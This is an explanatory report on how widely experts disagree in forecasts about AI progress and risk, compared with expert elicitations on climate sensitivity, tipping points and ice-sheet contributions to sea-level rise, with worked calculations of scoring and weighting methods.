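In August and September 2025, 277 experts estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem. The Millennium Prize problems are seven problems in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, and mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, the middle half of the answers ran from 30% to 81%. The lowest tenth were 10% or less, and the highest tenth were 95% or more.

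The Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the experts disagreed even more about 2040 than about 2030, which is true in percentage points, as the middle half of forecasts was 40 points wide for 2030 and 50 for 2040. But the ratio of the upper quartile to the lower fell from 6.7 for 2027 to 5 for 2030 and 2.7 for 2040. Neither trend means much, because when the forecasts are converted to odds, the upper quartile was about eight, nine and ten times the lower for the three years, so the experts disagreed by nearly the same amount each time.

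In their written reasons, experts with high forecasts often cited a statement by the head of Google DeepMind in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the Millennium problems. They also cited AI's gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sceptics replied that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Many sceptics started from the base rate of one solution in 25 years.

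On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They didn't discuss AI's part in it, but Alpöge wrote that he had found the proof "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model, according to Yates (2026) in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. OpenAI had already released a solution to another of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

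The usual score for a probability is its squared distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the 2040 question resolves as yes, the scores are:

- for an expert who said 95%: (1 − 0.95)² = 0.0025
- for the median expert, who said 60%: (1 − 0.60)² = 0.16
- for an expert who said 10%: (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81

An observer who trusted the 95% expert and the 10% expert equally should now favour the first by 9.5 to 1, since that expert gave the event 9.5 times the probability. But one event is weak evidence of general skill. A person who gives 95% to every exciting prediction would have scored just as well, and success here may not carry over to long-range forecasts.

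The question is formally still open. It resolves as yes only if the Clay institute credibly reports a solution found either by AI or by people who say AI substantially assisted them. In the second case, a majority of five specialists must also agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that people probably couldn't have produced it without the AI. A majority probably would agree. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), the developer of one of the programs that checked the proof simply calls it AI-written.

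The timetable is a bigger obstacle. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explains that the Clay institute counts a problem as solved only after the solution has appeared in a qualifying outlet, at least two more years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. Torres (2026) noted in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge released no ordinary paper because written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages.

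On Mayland's reading, the 2027 question will therefore resolve as no, even though the proofs arrived in 2026. He had given 2027 only a 2% chance because of the waiting period, so he would score 0.0004, where 0 is perfect. Someone who gave 80% because they correctly expected a proof in 2026 would score 0.64. Some of the disagreement about 2027 and 2030 therefore came from differences in how experts read the prize rules, or whether they had read them. Mayland warns that a vague question can leave "100 people forecasting 100 different questions". The 2040 answers are better evidence of what the experts thought about AI, because that date leaves plenty of time to meet the prize's procedural requirements.

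The same problem affects forecasts of when AGI will arrive. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review drafted mostly by language models, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the disagreement to differing definitions. They add that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and have the same data still often reach very different conclusions.

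### The scenario question

In the first wave of its survey, the institute described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid one, AI outcompetes any human programmer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The institute then asked what percentage of its panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality. The average answer was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one.

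Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that a share of votes is not a probability. If a forecaster expects Joe Biden to win 55% of the vote, that doesn't mean he has a 55% chance of winning. Similarly, an expert who expects 30% of panellists to choose a scenario will answer 30% whether they are barely confident in that estimate or almost certain of it.

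A blogger who writes as titotal worked through the consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*. To adapt one of the examples there, suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. Her best answer to the institute's question is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

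which is well above the probability she believes in. We can't recover the true probabilities from the published average, because some panellists probably answered the simpler question by mistake. At least one superforecaster has said that he did.

The wording also makes disagreement look smaller than it is. Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 5% chance and another gives it 80%, and both expect their colleagues to vote as in the example. Their answers will be about 24% and 76%, which differ by a factor of about three, although their own probabilities differ by a factor of 16. Even a reader who had every individual answer would greatly underestimate how much the panel disagreed.

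By 2 December 2025, the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question, arguing that nobody can objectively score a forecast of "rapid progress" because people may still disagree in 2030 about what happened, but that it can count votes and reward whoever predicted them best. Ezra Karger, a co-author, added that the error has no large effect on the report's five main findings. That seems fair, but the direct question would have been more useful for measuring disagreement, even without a way to score it. titotal suggested asking both questions.

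Bouchard also complained that the slow scenario already assumes a lot of progress, and so may bias answers towards faster progress. One of the report's authors replied that some people thought AI had already reached the level described in the slow scenario. If experts disagree this much about what AI can do now, they will disagree about what it can do in 2030 even if they expect the same rate of progress.

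The Forecasting Research Institute used the scenarios again in its ninth wave, in May and June 2026, this time as assumptions. It asked experts for the chance, by 2100, of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The median expert put it at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Two experts who accept both numbers could still differ by up to a factor of five in their overall estimates because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

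### The Delphi study

A Delphi study tries to remove disagreement that comes from misunderstanding. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with three rounds, held in late 2025. Experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk and gave reasons, read what the others had written, and could then change their answers. For each risk, they divided their probability among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy.

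As a group, the experts held AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies most responsible for dealing with the risks, and judged users and the public most vulnerable to them. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if organisations and governments add no new safeguards. With pragmatic safeguards, only five risks stayed above 10%, though all 24 stayed above 5%.

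The highest-rated risk was AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. The experts put its probability of catastrophe at 21.5% on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval shows how precisely the study measured the average, not how closely the experts agreed. If four times as many experts had disagreed just as much, it would be half as wide.

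A rough comparison with the longitudinal panel suggests a large difference between the two groups. In the ninth wave, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The experts gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 15% chance of an event by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher probability to a single kind of risk over nearly the same period, even though the death threshold was 20,000 times higher. Some of the gap may come from comparing an average with a median. The Delphi scale also counted intangible harms, which the other question left out.

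Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have pictured different harms for the same level of the scale. A loss of $100 billion is much easier to imagine than a million deaths, and someone thinking of the loss would reasonably give a higher probability. This ambiguity matters most for risks without a base rate. Fraud and privacy breaches already happen, so experts can start from known cases, but for a first catastrophe from dangerous capabilities they have to imagine both the event and its size. The experts found the scale hardest to apply to AI welfare, because none of its categories covered harm to an AI. Several said their ratings reflected confusion about the question rather than a view of how much the risk mattered.

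### Forecasts for the next year

Experts have more evidence to use when they forecast next year's score on a standard test. A group of 421 people, recruited mostly through social media and a newsletter, predicted at the end of 2024 and in early 2025 how AI would perform by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Test | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
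|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research (RE-Bench) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Advanced mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters did worse on questions about AI's effects on the world. They expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined annual revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks to "high", and OpenAI did so.

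These medians show how accurate the forecasts were, not how much the forecasters agreed, and the group was unusually like-minded, since 90% expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2040. The longitudinal panel's eighth wave gives better evidence of agreement. It asked about the longest software tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long they take a human expert. For the end of 2026, the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. All three groups could start from the same recent scores, and small differences in the rate of progress they expected had little time to add up by the end of the year. But when asked when AI would manage eight-hour tasks, experts gave a median of 2030, superforecasters 2028 and the public 2037, which were four, two and eleven years away.

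Experts who agree in this way can still be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that by late 2025, AI's scores had exceeded most panellists' short-term expectations.

### The spread in numbers

All rows below come from the longitudinal panel's experts. The last column is calculated from the quartile ratio, as before. The AGI ratio is the estimate based on individual uncertainty.

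| Question | Median | Middle half | Quartile ratio | Standard deviation of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps solve a Millennium problem by 2027 | 10% | 3% to 20% | 6.7 | about 0.6 |
| The same by 2030 | 20% | 10% to 50% | 5 | about 0.5 |
| The same by 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% | 2.7 | about 0.3 |
| AI's share of US electricity use in 2030 | 7% | 5% to 10% | 2 | about 0.2 |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of new drugs' US sales in 2040 | 25% | 10% to 50% | 5 | about 0.5 |
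| Wait for AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 24 years | not published | roughly 3 | roughly 0.4 |

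## Climate sensitivity and climate tipping points

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is how much the Earth's surface would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled from its pre-industrial level. Climate scientists have studied it for decades, and interviewers have repeatedly asked them for individual estimates, so it is a good test of how much experts in a mature field disagree about a physical quantity. Questions about climate tipping points, such as the disintegration of an ice sheet, are more like the AI catastrophe questions, because experts have to estimate the probability of something nobody has seen happen.

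### How evidence limits climate sensitivity

Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 4 extra watts of heat for every square metre of the Earth's surface. The surface then warms until the planet sends that much more heat back to space. The amount of warming this takes depends on the climate feedback, which is how many extra watts per square metre escape for each degree of warming:

sensitivity = 4 ÷ feedback

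A feedback of 1.6 gives a sensitivity of 2.5 degrees Celsius. Because sensitivity is calculated by dividing by the feedback, the same error changes the result more when the feedback is weak. Lowering the feedback from 2 to 1.6 raises the sensitivity by half a degree, while lowering it from 1.2 to 0.8 raises it by 1.7 degrees, from 3.3 to 5. This is one reason high sensitivities are hard to rule out.

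Scientists estimate the feedback from the physics of clouds, water vapour and ice, from the warming since industrialisation, and from ancient climates. Marvel and Webb (2025), in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*, show how much the resulting sensitivity can depend on the choice of evidence. They applied the same simple equation to two estimates of how much colder the planet was at the peak of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, and how strong the influences that cooled it were. A 2020 assessment that they helped to write put the cooling at 5 degrees, which gives a sensitivity between 1.2 and 3.7 degrees. Another study from that year put the cooling at 6.1 degrees and attributed it to a weaker influence, which gives 2.6 to 4.7 degrees. Marvel and Webb warn that the second study may overstate both the cooling and its certainty, because it relied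 on a single climate model. Still, two competent scientists could differ by a degree just because they trust different reconstructions.

### Interviews with individual experts

In 1995, Granger Morgan and David Keith published interviews with 16 leading American climate scientists. A report for the US Climate Change Science Program, CCSP (2008), describes strong agreement about climate sensitivity among all but one of them. The exception gave a far lower and narrower range than anyone else. The scientists disagreed much more about a closely related quantity, the temperature difference between the poles and the equator.

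Scientists had discussed climate sensitivity far more widely than the temperature difference. Since 1979 they had also had a standard range for it, 1.5 to 4.5 degrees, which anyone who was unsure could give as a respectable answer. Ha-Duong (2008) points out in *Hierarchical fusion of expert opinion in the Transferable Belief Model* that the 16 experts also shared data, models and ideas. Fifteen similar answers from such a group are weaker evidence than 15 independent ones would be.

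The lone dissenter makes it hard to combine the experts' answers into a single estimate. Ha-Duong found the experts in "complete contradiction" because no value was compatible with everyone's view. One earlier analysis took the median of the experts' answers at each percentile, which gives a single outlier almost no influence, and arrived at a 9% chance of a sensitivity above 4.5 degrees. Ha-Duong objects to deciding a scientific question by counting supporters, and proposes sorting experts into schools of thought that count equally. Marvel and Webb would instead give less weight to experts whose initial views fit the evidence badly. In their example, an expert certain of a feedback of 3, and so of a sensitivity of about 1.3 degrees, gets almost no weight in the average. CCSP warns that the outlier may be right, and often prefers to leave the answers uncombined. The quartile ratio does not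 help choose between these approaches, because one dissenter in 16 barely affects it.

In 2010, Kirsten Zickfeld, Morgan, Keith and a fourth colleague published new interviews with 14 leading climate scientists. The interviews covered three scenarios for how much extra heat greenhouse gases and other influences would trap. In the scenario with a moderate increase in trapped heat, the experts' median estimates of warming from 2000 to 2050 ranged from 0.8 to 1.8 degrees. Some experts' interquartile ranges did not overlap, so one expert gave at most a 25% chance to the range where another put half of the probability.

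Ten of the 14 experts gave more than a 17% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5 degrees. They disagreed about how warm 2050 would be, but agreed more about the most severe scenario, in which the extra heat reaches 7 watts per square metre in 2200. Thirteen of them saw at least a 50% chance that the climate in that scenario would undergo, or become committed to, a "basic state change".

### What an assessed range leaves out

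The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes a single range for climate sensitivity instead of a list of answers. Its latest full assessment, from 2021, gives a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C (at least 66% probability) and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C (at least 90%). The panel has only medium confidence in the upper end, largely because the lines of evidence don't all support the same limit, as Marvel and Webb explain.

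The likely range was 2 to 4.5 degrees in 2007 and 1.5 to 4.5 in 2013. RealClimate (2020), a blog by climate scientists, attributes the wider 2013 range to a then-unexplained conflict between the observed warming, which seemed to imply a lower sensitivity, and the other evidence. Researchers later resolved most of this conflict by accounting for where the oceans had warmed. The range is now half as wide as in 2013, although most of the experts interviewed in 2010 had expected their own uncertainty to shrink only modestly over 20 years.

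A likely range leaves up to a third of the probability outside it, or about 17% on each side if the split is even. The ten experts who gave more than 17% to values above 4.5 degrees therefore thought a high sensitivity more probable than the panel's range at the time implied. Morgan and his colleagues found a similar pattern when they interviewed 24 specialists on aerosols, the tiny airborne particles that mostly cool the planet. Thirteen gave ranges that extended clearly below the panel's 90% range, and seven gave ranges that extended above it. Morgan concludes in *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections* that the panel's consensus ranges may often be narrower than those of individual scientists. He recommends interviewing the authors separately before they start working towards a joint judgment.

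An assessed range also can't show whether the scientists behind it agree; that requires their separate answers. For example, two experts might both describe their uncertainty with a bell curve and a standard deviation of 0.7 degrees, but have medians of 2.5 and 3.5 degrees. An assessment that weighted them equally would have a likely range of about 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and give a 4% chance of more than 4.5. Two experts who agreed on a median of 3 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.86, would produce practically the same range and the same 4%.

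Some published estimates fall well outside the likely range. James Hansen, a former NASA climate scientist, argued with colleagues in 2025 that climate sensitivity is about 4.5 degrees. They think aerosols have hidden more of the warming than the panel assumes. Nic Lewis, an independent researcher, has a central estimate of 2.16 degrees and a likely range of 1.75 to 2.7. Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate research, attributes most of the gap between Lewis's estimate and the 2020 assessment to different parameter choices. It argues that values between 1.5 and 2 degrees are hard to believe because the world has already warmed by about 1.5 degrees, is still gaining heat, and has not yet experienced the full effect of doubled carbon dioxide.

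Hansen's estimate is about twice Lewis's. But Hansen's implies roughly an even chance of a sensitivity above 4.5 degrees, while Lewis's range implies a chance of about one in 1,000 if the logarithm of sensitivity follows a bell curve. These are two of the best-known outliers in the debate, so the gap between them is wider than the usual disagreement among climate researchers.

### How one degree becomes a factor of 36

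The two experts with medians of 2.5 and 3.5 degrees show the same effect without the extreme views. To find the chance that each gives to more than 4.5 degrees, count how many standard deviations lie between the median and 4.5:

- for the first expert: (4.5 − 2.5) ÷ 0.7 = 2.86, which leaves 0.2% above
- for the second expert: (4.5 − 3.5) ÷ 0.7 = 1.43, which leaves 7.7% above

The second probability is 36 times the first. The ratio depends heavily on the threshold:

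| Chance of a sensitivity above | Expert with median 2.5 | Expert with median 3.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 degrees | 24% | 76% | 3.2 |
| 4.5 degrees | 0.2% | 7.7% | 36 |
| 6 degrees | 0.00003% | 0.02% | about 600 |

The experts have the same medians and the same confidence in every row. The rows differ only in the outcome being estimated, which is further into the tail in each successive row.

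The bell curve exaggerates the effect somewhat. Estimates of climate sensitivity usually have a longer upper tail, because when the feedback is already weak, a small further reduction adds a lot of warming. Suppose the two experts keep their medians but apply the bell curve to the feedback, with a standard deviation of 0.3. They then give probabilities of 0.9% and 20% to a sensitivity above 4.5 degrees, and the ratio falls to 22.

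Even that is slightly more than the quartile ratio of about 20 for AI extinction in the 2023 survey. If asked only about the tail, these two experts would look as divided as AI researchers, although their best estimates are a degree apart. But AI researchers also disagree about more than the tail. Their estimates of the time until full automation of tasks had a quartile ratio of about 3.6, far more than the ratio of 1.4 between the two climate experts' best estimates of 2.5 and 3.5 degrees.

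### Whether one probability is enough

All of these comparisons assume that a scientist's opinion about climate sensitivity can be expressed as definite probabilities. In *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists’ uncertainty about climate change?*, Antony Millner and three colleagues tested this assumption with bets.

The researchers first asked 29 climate scientists for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of their estimates of climate sensitivity. A scientist whose 50th percentile is 3 degrees is saying the true value is equally likely to be above or below 3. The researchers then offered a choice between two bets. One paid $50 if a ball drawn from an urn of 50 red and 50 blue balls was red, and the other paid $50 if the sensitivity was above 3 degrees. A scientist who assigns 50% to both outcomes should not care which bet she takes. If she prefers the urn but is indifferent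 between betting on "above 3" and "below 3", she dislikes betting on odds she doesn't know, and no single probability can describe her beliefs.

Five of the 29 scientists made inconsistent choices of this kind about climate sensitivity. To check whether unknown odds were the reason, the researchers also gave them Daniel Ellsberg's test, in which one of two urns contains an unknown mixture of colours. Nine scientists avoided the unknown urn, and three of them were also inconsistent about the climate, compared with two of the other 20. If the two behaviours were unrelated, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. For bets on the 95th percentile alone, the figure was 4.5%. The inconsistent scientists did not have especially wide ranges, so the test seems to detect something other than ordinary uncertainty.

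The evidence is thin because the result depends on the choices of five people. The other 24 of the 29 acted as if they believed the probabilities they gave, which is reassuring for the interviews on climate sensitivity. However, Millner and colleagues chose one of the best-studied quantities in climate science, and they expect the problem to be worse for less familiar ones. The problem was also clearest in the upper tail, the range that matters for questions about disasters.

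Morgan's side of the field puts less weight on uncertainty about probabilities. CCSP advises against asking experts how sure they are of a probability, except when some know the science much better than others. If two people both give an event a 30% chance, but one knows the science well and the other hardly at all, asking how sure each is of the 30% reveals a difference that their shared estimate doesn't show.

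### Five tipping points

*Tipping points and cascading transitions* describes a tipping point as a threshold beyond which a tiny push causes a significant change. Scientists have limited data on where climate thresholds lie, and models reproduce some of the processes poorly, so Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, let experts give a lower and an upper probability. They interpret the two numbers as betting prices. An expert who answers 10% to 40% would pay at most 10 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and would sell such a ticket only for more than 40 cents.

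Between October 2005 and April 2006, 52 scientists filled in a computer questionnaire, and 43 of them gave probabilities that warming would trigger each event. They considered three levels of warming by 2200, measured from the year 2000: less than 2 degrees, 2 to 4 degrees, and more than 4 degrees. Triggering an event meant starting it or making it inevitable, even if it would take centuries to finish.

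| Event | Experts who gave a range | How they differed |
|---|---|---|
| The Atlantic's overturning circulation largely shuts down | 16 | Mostly low answers for small warming; the upper probabilities rise steeply with more |
| Greenland becomes largely free of ice | 13 | Some upper probabilities reach 90% even for small warming; one expert thinks the melting is probably avoidable at any level |
| The West Antarctic ice sheet breaks up into an archipelago | 14 | Wide differences throughout |
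| At least half of the Amazon rainforest dies back | 10 | Nearly all above 50% for strong warming, with one clear exception |
| The Pacific shifts towards lasting El Niño conditions | 10 | Two camps, which move apart as the warming increases |

Kriegler and colleagues traced several of these differences to particular arguments. On El Niño, two sceptics relied on comparisons of many climate models, which showed no consistent trend. Other experts gave more weight to the models that best reproduce the tropical Pacific, some of which do show a shift. The exception on the Amazon followed from the same dispute, because El Niño brings drought to the forest and this expert thought a lasting El Niño unlikely. On Greenland, experts disagreed about whether melting reinforces itself as the ice surface sinks and meltwater lubricates the base. For West Antarctica, the experts had no quantitative model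 results, and some mentioned missing data about the ice sheet's size in earlier warm periods.

Individual experts were also very uncertain. A third of their ranges covered at least half of the scale from 0% to 100%, and several covered nearly all of it. Over a fifth of the responses contained no probability, because the expert thought the question unsuitable or the event not dangerous.

### Why disagreement doesn't make an event remote

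Kriegler and colleagues called an event remote in an expert's view if the expert's upper probability was below 10%, and significant if the lower probability was above 10%. For warming below 2 degrees, 41% of the experts thought the Atlantic shutdown was more than remote, and 33% thought the El Niño shift was. A majority rated the event more than remote in every other combination of event and warming. For warming above 4 degrees, a majority considered all five events significant, and most put their lower probability for Greenland and the Amazon above 50%.

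They then calculated a lower bound for the chance of triggering at least one of the five events, using only estimates from specialists on each event and allowing for one event making another more likely. With the specialists weighted equally, the bound was 36% for warming of 2 to 4 degrees and 69% for warming above 4 degrees.

Equal weights are hard to justify when nobody knows whose judgment is better. The researchers therefore also let each specialist's weight vary from zero to twice the equal share, and chose the weights that gave the lowest result. In effect, the lower bound for each event came only from the more sceptical half of its specialists. This reduced the overall lower bounds to 16% and 56%, and the one for warming below 2 degrees from 10% to zero. The upper bound was 100% in nearly every case, so the calculation can't show that the true risk is moderate.

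These results support the study's main conclusion, that wide disagreement about an event doesn't mean experts consider it remote. If their answers are scattered between 5% and 95%, the average is far above zero, and someone who dismisses the event agrees only with the experts who gave the lowest estimates. People can easily miss this, because "scientists disagree about whether it will happen" sounds like a reason to wait. Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI also varied widely, with a quartile ratio of about 20, but their mean was 16%.

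The participants were volunteers, and scientists who worry about tipping points may have been keener to take part. Kriegler and colleagues reply that the answers were too scattered to come from a like-minded group. The scatter is reasonable evidence that the experts didn't all think alike, but a group with varied views can still lean towards concern. Naming an event may also make it seem more likely. The researchers tried to limit this effect by letting experts give zero as their lower probability, which they did in 71% of cases for small warming, 33% for medium and 10% for strong.

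More recent work often starts with a computer model instead of a panel. *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* models four of these elements, leaving out El Niño, with 11,000 combinations of thresholds, timescales and interactions. It defines tipping risk as the share of runs in which at least one element tips. Like an assessed range, this single result doesn't show how far scientists disagree about the thresholds.

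### The spread in numbers

The quartile ratio for warming by 2050 is estimated from the lowest and highest of 14 experts' medians, assuming they are about 3.4 standard deviations apart, as is typical for a group that size. The second row comes from interviews with 12 scientists about the Atlantic circulation, which Zickfeld and colleagues published in 2007 and Kriegler and colleagues summarise. It is a rough estimate, and it understates the disagreement because it leaves out the scientists who thought a shutdown was impossible.

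| Question and respondents | Lowest to highest answer | Quartile ratio | Standard deviation of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming from 2000 to 2050 with a moderate increase in trapped heat; 14 experts, 2010 | 0.8 to 1.8 degrees | about 1.4 | about 0.1 |
| Chance that the Atlantic circulation shuts down by 2100 with 4 to 8 degrees of warming; at most 12 experts, 2007 | 5% to 95% | roughly 3 to 5 | roughly 0.4 to 0.5 |
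| Lower probabilities for the five tipping points, small or medium warming; 43 experts, 2005–06 | from 0% | undefined, because over a quarter of the answers are zero | undefined |

For the Atlantic shutdown, the quartile ratio of the odds is larger, roughly 10 to 20.

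## Ice sheets and sea level, where experts are weighted by test questions

Greenland and Antarctica hold about 99.5% of the Earth's glacier ice, enough to raise the sea by some 65 metres if it all melted. Nobody knows how much of it will reach the ocean this century. Satellites have tracked whole ice sheets only since 1992, and computer models still simulate some of the most important processes poorly. Much of West Antarctica, for example, rests on rock below sea level, and floating shelves along its edge hold back the ice behind them. If warm water destroys the shelves, the loss of ice could speed up and become irreversible. Engineers still have to decide how high to build sea walls, so researchers have asked ice experts for estimates. In two studies, they also tested the experts and gave more weight to those who scored well.

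### Thirteen experts in 2012

Bamber and Aspinall (2013), in *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise*, invited 26 leading experts. Fourteen answered in 2010, and 13 of them answered the same questions again in 2012. Each expert gave a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for how fast the ice sheets of Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica would each be raising sea level in 2100. Bamber and Aspinall weighted and combined the answers, then assumed the rate would climb steadily from 2010. This gave a median rise of 29 cm by 2100, with a 90% range of 10 to 84 cm.

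A weighted combination doesn't show how far the experts disagreed. In *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, de Vries and van de Wal (2015) measured this from the individual answers, some of them read by eye off the published graphs, and counted every expert equally. They simulated thousands of totals by drawing from the spread of answers for each ice sheet. The middle half of the resulting medians ran from 25 to 51 cm, and the middle half of the 95th percentiles from 38 to 77 cm. The quartile ratio is about 2 in both cases, which may be somewhat too low if the draws for the three ice sheets were independent. A high answer for one would then often have been combined with a low answer for another, while a real expert may give high answers for all three.

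De Vries and van de Wal put the 95th percentile at 53 cm, compared with the original 84 cm. Part of the difference arises because a few experts with very high estimates for Antarctica also received a lot of weight. The original figure also depends on a curve fitted through only three percentiles. De Vries and van de Wal could move the 95th percentile from about 70 to about 120 cm by changing the curve's lowest allowed value, which no expert had been asked about.

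### How test answers become weights

The weights come from the classical model, a method that the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) explains how it works.

The organisers start with seed questions, whose answers they know or will soon learn. Bamber and Aspinall, for instance, asked for the average mass that Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps gained or lost in 2009/10. The experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each seed question, as they do for the study's main questions. These three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals. If an expert's probabilities are accurate, about 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the two middle ones and 5% in the highest.

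The calibration score measures how well the true values fit this pattern. The first step is to calculate

test statistic = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ ÷ pₖ)

where N is the number of seed questions, sₖ the share of true values that fell in interval k, and pₖ the share that should have. An empty interval adds nothing. Take two experts who each answer ten seed questions:

- The first has 3, 2, 2 and 3 true values in the four intervals. The statistic is 20 × [2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.45)] = 15.0.
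- The second has 0, 5, 5 and 0. The statistic is 20 × [2 × 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.45)] = 2.1.

The calibration score is the probability that an expert with accurate probabilities would get a statistic at least this large by chance, calculated from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The first expert scores about 0.002 because their ranges missed six of the ten true values when they should have missed one. The second expert scores about 0.55 because their ranges missed none, which is slightly too few. The best possible score with ten questions is 0.83, for an expert whose counts are 1, 4, 4 and 1.

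An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the method also rewards narrow ones. The information score compares each answer with a flat distribution over a range that covers everybody's answers:

information = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ ÷ bₖ)

where bₖ is the share of that range taken up by interval k. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 100 cm. An expert who gives percentiles of 20, 30 and 50 cm scores 0.86. Another who gives 10, 30 and 70 cm, a 90% range twice as wide, scores 0.29. The method averages this score over the questions.

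An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score. Calibration affects the weight more because it varies far more between experts. In the example, the second expert's calibration score is about 300 times the first's, so the first would still get far less weight even with three times the second's information score.

Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. Cooke proved that, with a cut-off in place, experts can maximise their expected weight in the long run only by stating what they really believe. The proof doesn't determine where the cut-off should be. Analysts usually choose it by dropping the worst-calibrated expert, then the next worst, and so on, scoring each combination on the seed questions as if it were a single expert, and keeping the one that scores best. The final answer is a linear pool, the weighted average of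 the remaining experts' probabilities.

An expert's score depends heavily on the number of seed questions. Bamber and Aspinall had only four, and wrote that more would have been desirable. With four questions, if one true value falls in each of an expert's four intervals, half the values are outside the 90% range, but the expert still scores 0.25. With 16 questions, the same rate of misses gives a score of 0.001.

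### The workshops of 2018

Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) used 16 seed questions in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*. They brought 13 experts together in Washington and nine near London, for two days each. The experts discussed the questions as a group but answered them in private, which took about six to eight hours. They considered two futures, in which warming since pre-industrial times reaches 2 or 5 degrees in 2100 and then stops. Fixing the temperature kept disagreement about climate sensitivity out of the answers.

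For each ice sheet, the experts estimated snowfall, meltwater runoff and the flow of ice into the sea, as well as how these were linked. For example, they estimated how likely Greenland's runoff was to exceed their 95th percentile if its ice flow did. The probability would be 5% if the two were unrelated, but a very warm Greenland might well produce both. Accounting for such links raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

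The weighted combination gave these contributions from the ice sheets by 2100:

| Warming by 2100 | Median | 17th to 83rd percentile | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees | 26 cm | 12 to 53 cm | 3 to 81 cm |
| 5 degrees | 51 cm | 22 to 112 cm | 7 to 178 cm |

When Bamber and colleagues added the other causes of sea-level rise, such as the expansion of seawater as it heats up, the total for 5 degrees of warming had a median of 111 cm and a 95th percentile of 238 cm.

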